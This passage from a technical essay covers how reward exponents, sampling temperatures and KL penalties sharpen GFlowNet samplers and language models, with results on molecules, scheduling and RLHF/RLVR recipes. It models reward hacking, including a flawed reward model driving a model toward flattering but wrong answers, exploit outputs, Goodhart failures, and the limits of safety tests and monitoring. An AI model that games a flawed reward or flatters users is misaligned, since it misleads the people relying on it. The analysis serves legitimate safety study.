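Limiting the building blocks available to a sampler can also make it greedy without changing β. A bandit algorithm, which balances options that have worked well against options it has seldom tried, chooses 30 of the 105 molecular building blocks at a time. With β = 8, this method found 14,913 distinct sEH binders with predicted scores above 7.5, while standard training found 2,507. The average similarity among the top thousand rose only from 0.47 to 0.49. QGFN, a sampler with adjustable greediness, found 8,567 with a similarity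 of 0.54.

### Greediness from the training rule

Chen and colleagues get a similar effect by changing the training loss. A GFlowNet has a forward policy, which picks the next building step, and a backward policy, which retraces the steps from a finished object. Ordinary training gives the two equal weight. Chen and colleagues instead give the forward policy a weight α and the backward policy 1 − α. For a path of m steps that ends in object x, training then aims at

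α^m · Z · P_F(path) = (1 − α)^m · R(x) · P_B(path)

Here P_F is the probability of building the object along that path, and P_B is the probability of retracing it. At α = 0.5 the two factors cancel, which restores the ordinary rule. Above 0.5, the gradient of the loss gains an extra term that is largest for improbable paths. Training therefore suppresses those paths sooner and concentrates probability on the paths that already look good.

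The exponent changes the target distribution, whereas α mainly changes how the network learns it. If every object takes the same number of steps, the α factors are identical for all objects and cancel when the probabilities are normalized, so a perfectly trained network would still sample in proportion to reward. Real networks are not perfectly trained, and their sampling probabilities tracked rewards much less closely when α was held fixed at some values. Chen and colleagues therefore use a value of α other than 0.5 for the first 80% or 90% of training and then return it to 0.5.

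They tested whether this helps at several reward temperatures, using a synthetic task in which the sampler fills a set with 80 elements chosen from 100. The reward is the product of the elements' individual scores. The table shows the average number of distinct sets found whose reward exceeded 700,000, when the sampler was trained with a version of the loss that gives credit for partly built sets.

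| Temperature | β | Ordinary training | With α adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 57 |
| 1 | 1 | 248 | 2,239 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12,932 | 19,088 |

Doubling β from 1 to 2 multiplied the yield of ordinary training by 52. Adjusting α multiplied the yield by nine at β = 1 but only by 1.5 at β = 2, possibly because the higher exponent had already made the sampler almost as greedy as was useful. Chen and colleagues call the two adjustments complementary, and adjusting α matched or improved on ordinary training at all three temperatures. But the combination can overshoot. With another loss, trajectory balance, the α version found 592 high-reward sets at β = 1 and only 58 at β = 2.

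On sEH molecules, with β fixed at 4, raising the greediness α from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the number of distinct molecules scoring above 7 from about 6 to 25 under the loss used in the table. The average score of the top thousand didn't improve, and at α = 0.9 it was 6.47, compared with 6.69 under ordinary training.

### What over-sharpening costs

Some loss of diversity follows from the formula. At β = 20, an object with half the best reward has less than a millionth of the best object's weight. Losing such middling objects can hurt a search even if nobody wants them, because the search often has to pass through them to reach good ones.

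Greedy training has a similar effect. In the set task at β = 1, adjusting α raised the average overlap among the top thousand sets from 0.76 to 0.88 under one of the losses. With 80 elements per set, two typical sets differed in about 11 elements before the change and about 5 after it, although Chen and colleagues call such increases slight.

In mode collapse, a sampler misses even peaks that its own target distribution contains. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, trace part of the problem to the standard loss, which squares the difference between the log-probabilities of the model and the target. When the network trains on its own samples, this loss pushes it in the same direction as the reverse KL divergence, a measure of mismatch averaged over those samples. A peak that the network never samples adds nothing to that average, so the loss doesn't move the network back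 toward it. Higher exponents make missed peaks more likely because they deepen the low-reward valleys between peaks.

Fawkes and Hartford derive a family of losses that have the same ideal solution as the standard loss but penalize missed peaks more heavily. On a synthetic grid, samplers trained with two of these losses found more peaks than those trained with the standard one, and on molecules their choices stayed more varied. A developer could use such a loss to raise β with less risk of collapse, though it would not restore the diversity lost by sharpening the target.

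Large exponents also make training numerically unstable. The standard loss uses β · log R, so the spread of its targets grows in proportion to β and the squared errors in proportion to β². For rewards between 0.01 and 1, the largest squared gap between two targets is 21 at β = 1 and about 8,500 at β = 20. A few extreme objects can then dominate an update.

A sampler that is too greedy can look successful at first. When Yu and colleagues permanently removed low-scoring building blocks instead of letting the bandit reconsider them, the sampler quickly found many good molecules and then ran out of new ones. It ended with 1,069 distinct molecules scoring above 7.5, while the version that kept revising its choices found 12,089.

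### Where the pressure stops

In these experiments, researchers have practical reasons to sharpen, even without rivalry or recklessness. Sampling in direct proportion to reward wastes most draws, and researchers judge samplers by their average reward or by how many high-scoring objects they find. Yu and colleagues list the oversampling of low-reward regions among the faults of existing GFlowNets, although proportional sampling requires drawing often from such regions if they are large enough. On these benchmarks, developers stop raising β when the sampler collapses or training becomes unstable, so better training methods would let them raise it further.

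In drug discovery, errors in the predicted binding score also limit how far the exponent can usefully be raised. The 2021 predictor had a mean squared error of 0.6 on test molecules, or a typical error of about 0.8 points. At β = 4, a molecule with a predicted score of 8.5 is 1.3 times as likely as one with 8. At β = 64 on the same scale, it would be 48 times as likely, even though the difference in scores is smaller than the typical error. The predictor is also likely to be least reliable at the high scores that sharpening favors. In their best run, Bengio and colleagues found 2,339 molecules with predicted scores above 8, and only 39 of them were in the predictor's dataset.

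A chemist who pays for laboratory tests therefore has an interest in keeping β moderate. Suppose each family of similar molecules has a 30% chance of really binding, and a batch has room for 200 molecules. Filling the batch from one family gives a 70% chance that every test fails. Spreading it evenly over 20 independent families gives the same expected number of successes but lowers that chance to below 0.1%.

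Bengio and colleagues simulated such a cycle, replacing laboratory tests with a docking program, which estimates binding from a molecule's structure. They started with 2,000 scored molecules, then in each round generated 200 more, scored them and retrained the predictor. The GFlowNet consistently found better molecules than MARS, the method based on small random changes, and its final molecules were more varied (their average similarity was 0.54, compared with 0.64 for MARS). Most benchmarks lack this correction and use the same predictor to train and grade a sampler, so a molecule that the predictor wrongly scores highly counts as a success.

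Sometimes the error is obvious because chemists already know what a sensible value looks like. Bengio and colleagues also tried rewarding logP, a measure of how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water. The GFlowNet soon found molecules with values above 20, whereas ibuprofen's is between 3.5 and 4. The researchers judged such molecules biologically uninteresting, so they concentrated on docking scores, which are much harder to maximize.

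These studies counted high predicted scores and did not measure safety, so a toxic molecule that binds well would have raised the count. Suppose one of the hundred excellent candidates in the opening example is toxic and the predictor overrates it, giving it a reward of 12 instead of 10. The sampler would produce it in about one draw in 83,000 at β = 1, 1% of draws at β = 4, 4% at β = 8, 28% at β = 20 and 98% at β = 48. A laboratory would probably notice the repeated molecule well before β = 48, but at β = 8 the batch would still look varied, and only a toxicity test would reveal the problem.

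## Samplers with an adjustable temperature: who gets to set it

In most of the molecule experiments, researchers chose β before training and had to train another network to try another value. A temperature-conditional GFlowNet takes the temperature as an input, alongside the half-built object. Whoever runs the trained network can therefore adjust it from nearly uniform sampling to nearly maximizing reward by changing one number.

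### One network for many temperatures

*Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, from Qualcomm's AI research group, applied this design to a problem in compilers, the software that prepares programs for hardware. A computation consists of many operations, some of which need the results of others. A schedule assigns each operation to one of four identical devices and sets the order in which each device runs its operations. Running every candidate schedule on real hardware would take too long, so a simple proxy model estimates the total time, assuming that data moves between devices instantly. The speedup U is the time one device would need divided by the estimated time, so it cannot exceed 4.

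Because a reward equal to the speedup had proved too flat, the researchers used an exponential one:

log R(x) = (U(x) − m) / σ

Here σ is the temperature and m is the number of devices, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The table shows how much more likely the sampler is to draw a schedule with a speedup of 3.1 than one with a speedup of 3.0.

| Temperature σ | Exponent 1/σ | How many times likelier the faster schedule is |
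|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 22,000 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 485 million |

In training, each batch of 100 sampled schedules used a single temperature between 0.01 and 1. The researchers drew it log-uniformly, so about half of the temperatures fell below 0.1, compared with 9% under uniform draws. The researchers chose log-uniform draws because the sampler changes quickly near zero and very little at high temperatures.

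A flow-continuity theorem supports the idea that one network can cover the whole range of temperatures. Suppose a sequence of rewards R₁, R₂, and so on approaches a reward R at every finished object. Then for any flow that fits R, there are flows fitting the rewards in the sequence that approach that flow. The proof builds them by multiplying the flow along each path to an object x by Rᵢ(x)/R(x). The total arriving at x is then Rᵢ(x), as required, and the multiplier approaches 1. The right flows thus change continuously with temperature, and neural networks can approximate continuous functions. But the theorem shows only that suitable flows exist, not that training finds them or that a network behaves well at temperatures outside its training range.

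The researchers nevertheless ran the network at σ = 0.005, half the lowest training temperature, and the speedups rose and clustered more tightly, as intended. Training over a range also worked better than training at one low temperature. A network trained only at 0.01 found worse schedules than one trained only at 0.03, while a network trained on the whole range and then run at 0.01 found the best of the three. Temperature conditioning partly removes the instability that was one reason developers avoided raising β.

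Even at σ = 0.005, the GFlowNet's schedules were more varied than those from the reinforcement learning method PPO. For one computation with about 78 operations, the researchers drew 1,000 schedules from each method, kept the 100 with the best proxy estimates, and chose the best of those by testing them on more realistic simulated hardware. PPO was slightly ahead on the proxy, with a speedup of 3.28 to the GFlowNet's 3.21. When limited bandwidth slowed data transfer, the GFlowNet reached 1.78 and PPO 1.38. When the only error was in the estimated running times, the two were about equal. An exponent of 200 on this scale therefore left enough variety to protect against some proxy errors, but only because the researchers could use a second test to find the schedules that worked.

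### Scaling the scores for each step

*Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets* reports that feeding β into a network's layers makes training numerically difficult, because different temperatures call for outputs of very different sizes. Its design, Logit-GFN, acts on the logits, the raw scores that a network gives to the possible next steps before it turns them into probabilities:

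P(s′ | s, β) ∝ exp(a(s, s′) / f(β))

Here a(s, s′) is the score for moving from the partly built object s to s′, and f is a small learned network that converts β into a temperature for individual steps. As β rose, the learned f(β) fell towards zero, which made each choice sharper.

The simple rule f(β) = 1/β would generally be wrong, because β applies to finished objects and f(β) to single steps. *QGFN* (2024), a paper on another way to adjust greediness, gives an example that shows the difference. A left door leads to 100 further doors with a reward of 1 behind each, and a right door leads to a single reward of 100. The totals are equal, so at β = 1 a proportional sampler chooses left or right with equal probability. Setting β = 2 squares each reward, so the left side still totals 100 but the right side becomes 10,000, and the sampler should go right 99% of the time. Logit scaling alone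 cannot make this change, because the two doors had equal logits at β = 1 and dividing both by the same number leaves them equal. A fuller version of Logit-GFN therefore also feeds β into the layers.

The researchers compared the versions on a three-dimensional grid small enough to calculate the target exactly. They trained the conditional networks on β between 1 and 3. The table gives the distance (in units of 10⁻⁵) between the actual and intended distributions, so lower is better.

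| Network | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit scaling, with β also fed into the layers | 3.61 | 2.38 | 1.49 | 1.28 | 1.96 |
| Logit scaling only | 3.93 | 2.78 | 2.13 | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| β fed into the layers only | 3.62 | 2.47 | 1.48 | 2.93 | 5.51 |
| A separate network for each β | 3.69 | 2.48 | 5.36 | 5.37 | 5.36 |

The separate networks failed at β = 3 and above, even though each was specialized for a single exponent. Two of the conditional designs were about equally accurate up to β = 3, but their accuracy differed sharply at β = 5, so accuracy inside the training range did not predict accuracy outside it.

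The same paper also tested much larger jumps in β on two tasks, designing DNA strings and designing RNA strings. The networks were trained at β between 10 and 50 and then run at values up to 5,000. The DNA training data came only from the lower-scoring half of the possible strings, yet at high β, Logit-GFN produced strings that scored better than anything in that data. A biologist would welcome this, but it also means that a user who raises β can get outputs that nobody could have found by inspecting the training set.

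The experiments raised the reward to the stated β times a constant between 3 and 8, which varied by task and followed settings from earlier work. On the sEH binding task the constant was 6, so β = 5 meant raising the reward to the power 30.

### QGFN: adding greediness after training

QGFN leaves β fixed and adds a second network. This network estimates an action value, Q, which is the average final reward to expect after a given step. In the door example, Q is 1 for the left door and 100 for the right. A number p between 0 and 1 then controls how much Q influences the GFlowNet, under one of three rules:

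- **p-greedy:** with probability p, take the step with the highest Q, and otherwise follow the GFlowNet.
- **p-quantile:** discard the fraction p of steps with the lowest Q, and follow the GFlowNet among the rest.
- **p-of-max:** discard every step whose Q is below p times the highest Q, and follow the GFlowNet among the rest.

At p = 0.4, a sampler using the p-greedy rule opens the right-hand door 70% of the time, while one using p-of-max never opens the left-hand door. The p-greedy rule keeps every object reachable, but the other two rules can exclude some.

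Raising p and raising β have different effects. If building an object takes only one step, p-greedy gives the highest-reward object a probability of at least p, however rare it was. In the earlier example with rare exploits, they made up 0.004% of draws at β = 1. Adding p-greedy with p = 0.4 and an accurate Q would raise this to just over 40%, which tempering reaches only near β = 12.7. With p-greedy, the other draws would keep their old proportions, so most of the output would look as it did before.

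The paper's comparison used 1,000 molecules from each sampler on the task of building sEH binders from fragments. The ordinary GFlowNet and the QGFN versions were all trained at β = 32.

| Sampler | Average reward | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 0.780 | 0.545 |
| Logit scaling, run at β = 78 | 0.717 | 0.689 |
| QGFN, p-greedy | 0.950 | 0.551 |
| QGFN, p-quantile | 0.955 | 0.509 |
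| QGFN, p-of-max | 0.969 | 0.514 |

All three QGFN rules raised the reward substantially with almost no loss of diversity. Logit scaling did badly here, and its diversity collapsed at higher β. This conflicts with the strong results in the logit-scaling paper, perhaps because the tasks differ. That paper built molecules from 18 blocks, whereas the QGFN paper used 72 fragments and a far larger space. The logit-scaling results here also come from the QGFN paper's own runs of the method.

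QGFN's greediness can be adjusted after training. A model trained with p-greedy at p = 0.4 gave higher average rewards as p increased, and it also worked with the other two rules. Making greediness adjustable increased training time from about three and a half hours to over six.

The researchers also attached a trained Q to GFlowNets that had been trained without it. Without any retraining, p-of-max raised the average reward from 0.780 to 0.953 for one GFlowNet and from 0.716 to 0.939 for another. Someone who did not train a sampler could therefore sharpen it, if they had a good estimate of Q and could change the probability of each step. The same method could also make a sampler safer. The paper suggests training Q to predict a property such as toxicity, then discarding steps that lead towards it.

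### Who can change the exponent

Several people's choices together determine the effective exponent, and a safety test covers only the combination in place when it was run. The table's last two columns are inferences from how these samplers work, not descriptions of published practice in the GFlowNet papers, which treat the adjustable temperature as a convenience.

| Who | How they can change it | What a test at one setting leaves open | What could fix the setting |
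|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever defines the reward | Shift or rescale the scores | The same β with a rewritten reward | Freeze and record the reward scale, and retest after changes |
| Whoever trains | Choose β, its range or a greedier loss | Any retrained version | Train at a single moderate exponent |
| Whoever deploys | Set β or p, attach a Q, filter the outputs | The system with these additions | Test the complete system and log its settings |
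| The user | Change an exposed setting, or draw many outputs and keep the best | The rest of the permitted range | Limit the range and the number of draws on the server, and test the whole range |
| Anyone with the weights | Remove limits, retrain or attach a Q | Every sharper setting they can reach | Little after release, so test the sharpest feasible settings beforehand |

Suppose a company tests the sampler from the rare-exploit example at β = 4 but lets users set β as high as 12. Exploits make up 0.10% of draws at β = 4 and 29% at β = 12. A test of 1,000 draws at β = 4 would include no exploits about 36% of the time.

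If testers find an exploit and know the rewards, they can estimate the risk at another exponent β′ by weighting each draw by R^(β′ − β), where R is its reward. Going from β = 4 to β = 8, an ordinary output gets a weight of 1, a good output 16 and an exploit 256. A sample of 360 ordinary outputs, 639 good ones and one exploit gives an estimated exploit share of 2.4%, which agrees with the exact figure. A sample without an exploit gives an estimate of zero, so reweighting works only for harms that have already appeared. The estimate is also reliable only if the network follows the formula at the new exponent.

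Testing only at β = 12 would reveal the exploits quickly, since ten draws would include at least one exploit 97% of the time. But it would miss harmful outputs with low rewards, which are common only at low exponents. Testing only at the two ends of the permitted range could still miss harmful outputs with middling rewards, which can be most common at exponents in between. An evaluation therefore has to sample at several exponents across the range.

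Logs would need to include more than β. For Logit-GFN on sEH, recording only "β = 5" would have been misleading, because the full exponent was 30. Training details can matter too. *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (2026) sets a floor of −25 on β · log R during training but not in evaluation, so during training the worst objects count as somewhat better than the stated exponent implies.

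Training a sampler at a single exponent does little to stop someone from changing its temperature later. Attaching a Q makes this possible, and other kinds of generative model allow similar workarounds. *Scalable Inference-Time Annealing with Surrogate Likelihood Estimators* (2026) uses a flow model, which turns random noise into samples, and trains it only at a high temperature. Reducing the variance of the starting noise then gives approximate low-temperature samples without changing the network.

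Adjusting the temperature can also produce a distribution other than the intended one. *BCT* (2026) finds that, in language models that turn noise into text, the usual way of lowering the temperature exposes the model to intermediate states unlike those in its training. A version trained to account for temperature performed better at very low temperatures. This is a reason for safety evaluators to test a sharpened model directly rather than rely on calculations from its behaviour at the original temperature.

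### Temperature in commercial language models

Many developers know temperature as a setting in language model interfaces. That setting changes the probabilities of the next token (a word or part of a word) without using a reward. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and renormalizes. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, T = 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. A low temperature makes the text more typical of the model, but not necessarily higher in reward. The setting also applies to one token at a time and doesn't account for how many different answers could follow each token.

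A language model trained to match rewards can have both kinds of temperature. *FlowRL* (2025), which trains a model this way to solve math problems, reports results at sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. These temperatures change how the trained model picks words but don't affect its training reward.

Two major companies have recently stopped letting users set the sampling temperature for some models. In 2025, Anthropic let developers set either the temperature or top_p, a related setting that excludes the least likely words, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists both settings as no longer supported for Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenRouter ignores any value a developer sends. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* gives the same rule for Claude Sonnet 5.

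OpenAI has made a similar change. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1. According to another forum post, *New Responses reasoning.content*, some later reasoning models accept a temperature if the developer turns reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither custom temperatures nor turning reasoning off, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The changelog's November entry for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, mentions no change to the temperature rule.

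The restriction shows that a company can enforce a fixed setting on its servers, but it is not evidence of a safety policy, because OpenAI gives no reason for it in the changelog. Astra also no longer returns the probabilities of its words, which would make it harder for an outsider to steer it step by step with their own Q. In the same entry, OpenAI announced monitoring that checks the model's work as an agent for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. A company that offered an adjustable reward exponent could combine limits and monitoring in the same way, though this is an inference and OpenAI does not describe it.

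Even when the temperature is locked, users can request many answers and keep the one that scores best on their own measure. Developers can also choose an effort level, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. If more reasoning helps a model find answers that exploit a flawed score, a test at one effort level is weak evidence of how the model behaves at the others. The companies keep control of the most influential setting, because their training determines how strongly a model's word probabilities already favour highly rewarded answers.

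## Reinforcement learning on language models: the penalty that limited sharpening, and its removal

For several years, developers who trained language models with reinforcement learning included a penalty that acts as a temperature. Many recipes for reasoning models have since dropped it.

The penalty became common with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. The penalty makes it costly to move away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. Training maximizes

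average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio π/π_ref over answers drawn from π. Its unit is the nat, and it is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing a model's answers, includes a short derivation of the distribution that maximizes this objective:

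π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / λ)

This is the exponential form of the reward-proportional sampler, with the reference model as the base distribution and 1/λ as the exponent. Halving λ doubles the exponent, and setting λ to 0 leaves only reward maximization.

Suppose a reference model gives an accurate answer 90% of the time and a flattering but wrong answer 10% of the time. The reward model mistakenly scores the accurate answer 1 and the flattering one 2.

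| Weight λ | Exponent 1/λ | Share of flattering answers | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0 | Unlimited | 100% | 2.30 |

A developer can also sharpen the model without changing λ, by periodically replacing the reference with the current model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this lead to the same optimum as dividing λ by k. Five rounds with λ fixed at 1 would therefore produce flattering answers 94% of the time. In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference and lowering λ affected the proxy reward equally, but resetting gave a significantly higher true reward. Two training runs with the same nominal exponent can thus differ in quality depending on how they were trained.

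### Training time as an exponent

With λ set to zero, a model moves toward reward maximization gradually as it trains. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyses an idealized form of training in which a model chooses among strategies for solving problems. After training time τ, each strategy's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(τ · f), where f is the strategy's average success rate, so training time acts as the exponent.

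Suppose one strategy solves 70% of problems, another solves the remaining 30%, and the model starts by using each half the time. At τ = 5, it uses the first strategy 88% of the time, and its average success rate rises from 50% to 65%. But its success rate on the problems that only the second strategy solves falls from 50% to 12%.

If the objective includes the penalty, the exponent s in this idealized training grows at a rate of 1 − λs, so it levels off at 1/λ. Without the penalty, it grows for as long as training continues. The table shows both cases for the flattering answer.

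| Training time | Exponent at λ = 0.2 | Share of flattering answers | Exponent at λ = 0 | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 22% | 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 72% | 5 | 94% |
| 20 | 4.9 | 94% | 20 | Over 99.99% |

Runs with and without the penalty pass through the same series of distributions, and the penalty only determines where the series ends. A developer could get the same result without a penalty by stopping early, but would have to know when to stop.

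### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer keeps optimizing a language model against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called it the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

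The gold reward first rose and then fell as optimization continued. Gao and colleagues fitted the curves with d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

- **Best of n:** gold reward = d · (α − γ · d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold reward = d · (α − γ · log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain, and γ describes how strongly errors in the proxy reduce the result. For example, if α = 1 and γ = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

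Larger proxies had a smaller γ, so they could be optimized further. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training but reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence.

Varying the weight of the KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. The penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, as the idealized calculation predicts, and the researchers compare this effect to early stopping. At the same KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, though they warn that the result may depend heavily on training settings.

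An ordinary developer sees only the proxy reward and can't tell when the gold reward peaks, so a limit chosen in advance is more useful to them. The gold model also leaves out the errors people make when they label answers, since they sometimes choose one that only appears to match what they want.

The pattern also appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data, and treated GPT-4's judgements as the ground truth. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

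### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 experiments did not yield a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

In this model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log m). Since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, the data cap the gain at about σ√(2 log(2M)). Limiting KL divergence to K separately caps the gain at σ√(2K). The lower cap applies, so K should grow in step with log M. A smaller K wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks optimizing errors.

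Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and held for both best-of-n selection and exponential tilting.

The rule also implies a limit on the exponent. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, an exponent of 1/λ raises the average reward by σ²/λ and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2λ²) nats from the original model. Setting that divergence equal to log M gives 1/λ = √(2 log M)/σ. Ten times as much data, 3 million comparisons instead of 300,000, would justify an exponent only 9% higher. This calculation assumes that every comparison is relevant to every prompt, but the limit grows so slowly with M that a developer who raises the exponent quickly will exceed what the data can justify.

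### Errors with heavy tails

In these studies, limiting KL divergence also limits how much reward a model can gain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and ask how often the error is extremely large. In a light-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, the probability of an extreme value falls very quickly as the value grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential.

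Suppose the reference model's answers get a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t², so a reward above 1,000 occurs once in a million answers. If a trained model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference, they add at least 10 to the average reward, while the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. If the model instead gives answers with rewards above a million, once in 100,000 times, they still add at least 10, but the KL divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. The true value barely changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. If the reward followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

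The loophole exists because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio. In the first case, the high-scoring answers became 10,000 times more likely, but they are only 1% of the total. A quantilizer, which limits the largest density ratio, would have ruled this out.

Light tails give the opposite result if the error is also independent of the true value. The factor exp(r/λ) is then a product of one factor for the true value and one for the error. If the error's factor has a finite average, it cancels when the probabilities are normalized, and the true value is tilted as it would be under an accurate reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value has no upper limit, lowering λ raises its average without limit.

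They tested two openly available reward models and found mostly light tails. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, the rewards looked close to a bell curve. They also searched for sequences of tokens with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026. This makes catastrophic failure unlikely for those reward models, but it doesn't establish the favourable result, because errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. An error that favours long answers, for example, will affect good and bad answers differently. The gold reward in the 2022 experiments also rose and then fell, whereas it would only rise if the errors were independent and followed a bell curve.

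Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The rewards that became common for reasoning models are bounded.

### Why reasoning-model recipes dropped the penalty

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. Developers train them largely on math and programming problems, where a program can check the result. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its original form includes a KL penalty.

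*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the penalty. It argues that RLHF aims to change the model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model, but a reasoning model may have to move a long way, so the penalty is unnecessary. The recipe also replaces the learned reward model, which training could exploit, with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter base model, DAPO scored 50 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 47 for DeepSeek's earlier recipe and 30 for basic GRPO. The paper credits the rise from 30 to 50 to five other changes and doesn't measure the effect of removing the penalty separately.

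Other recipes made the same choice, with different degrees of justification:

- *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in removing the penalty.
- *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) leaves it out because earlier work found its effect on reasoning "often negligible or counterproductive". The paper also reports the case for keeping it, which is that the penalty stabilizes training and reduces overfitting to misleading rewards.
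- Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, set it to zero by default. When they added a penalty, performance got worse.

By 2026, training without a KL penalty had become ordinary. Applied Compute, a company that trains models by reinforcement learning, says most modern recipes have neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues against relying on the penalty even in RLHF, because a KL limit restricts the damage a faulty reward can do, but the model still optimizes that reward within the limit. The paper recommends correcting the reward itself and calls the penalty a last-resort hedge. This argument supports doing more than applying a penalty, but a developer who cannot tell which rewards are wrong may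 still need the hedge.

This evidence mainly concerns published recipes. *DAPO* notes that the reports on OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 left out key training details, so practice inside the leading companies is harder to judge.

### Entropy collapse

Without the penalty, training often sharpens the model so fast that it stops improving. Researchers track sharpening through policy entropy, the average uncertainty in the model's choice of next token. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. Entropy fell steeply at the start of every run and then approached zero. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps.

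Performance R and entropy H followed a simple curve:

R = c − a · exp(H)

The constants a and c depend on the model and training data, but three algorithms gave the same curve. With a = 0.2 and c = 0.7, accuracy would be 16% at an entropy of 1, 37% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. It could not rise further, because entropy cannot fall below zero. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

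Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. In each update, the change in entropy is roughly proportional to minus the covariance between an action's log-probability and its advantage, which is how much better than average it scored. Entropy falls when the model's likely choices earn high rewards, because training makes them even likelier, and it rises when a rare choice earns a high reward. The covariance stayed positive throughout their training, so entropy kept falling. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the same feedback loop in a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

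The usual remedies worked poorly. An entropy bonus had little effect at small weights, kept entropy stable at 0.005 without improving results, and made entropy explode at 0.01. Cui and colleagues therefore targeted the few tokens with the highest covariance. Their Clip-Cov method randomly selects high-covariance tokens, amounting to 0.02% of all tokens, and excludes them from each update. KL-Cov penalizes the tokens with the very highest covariance, between 0.02% and 0.2% of the total. *DAPO* had tried Clip-Higher, which loosens the cap on how much one update can raise a token's probability. Under the standard cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to nearly 100%.

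The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

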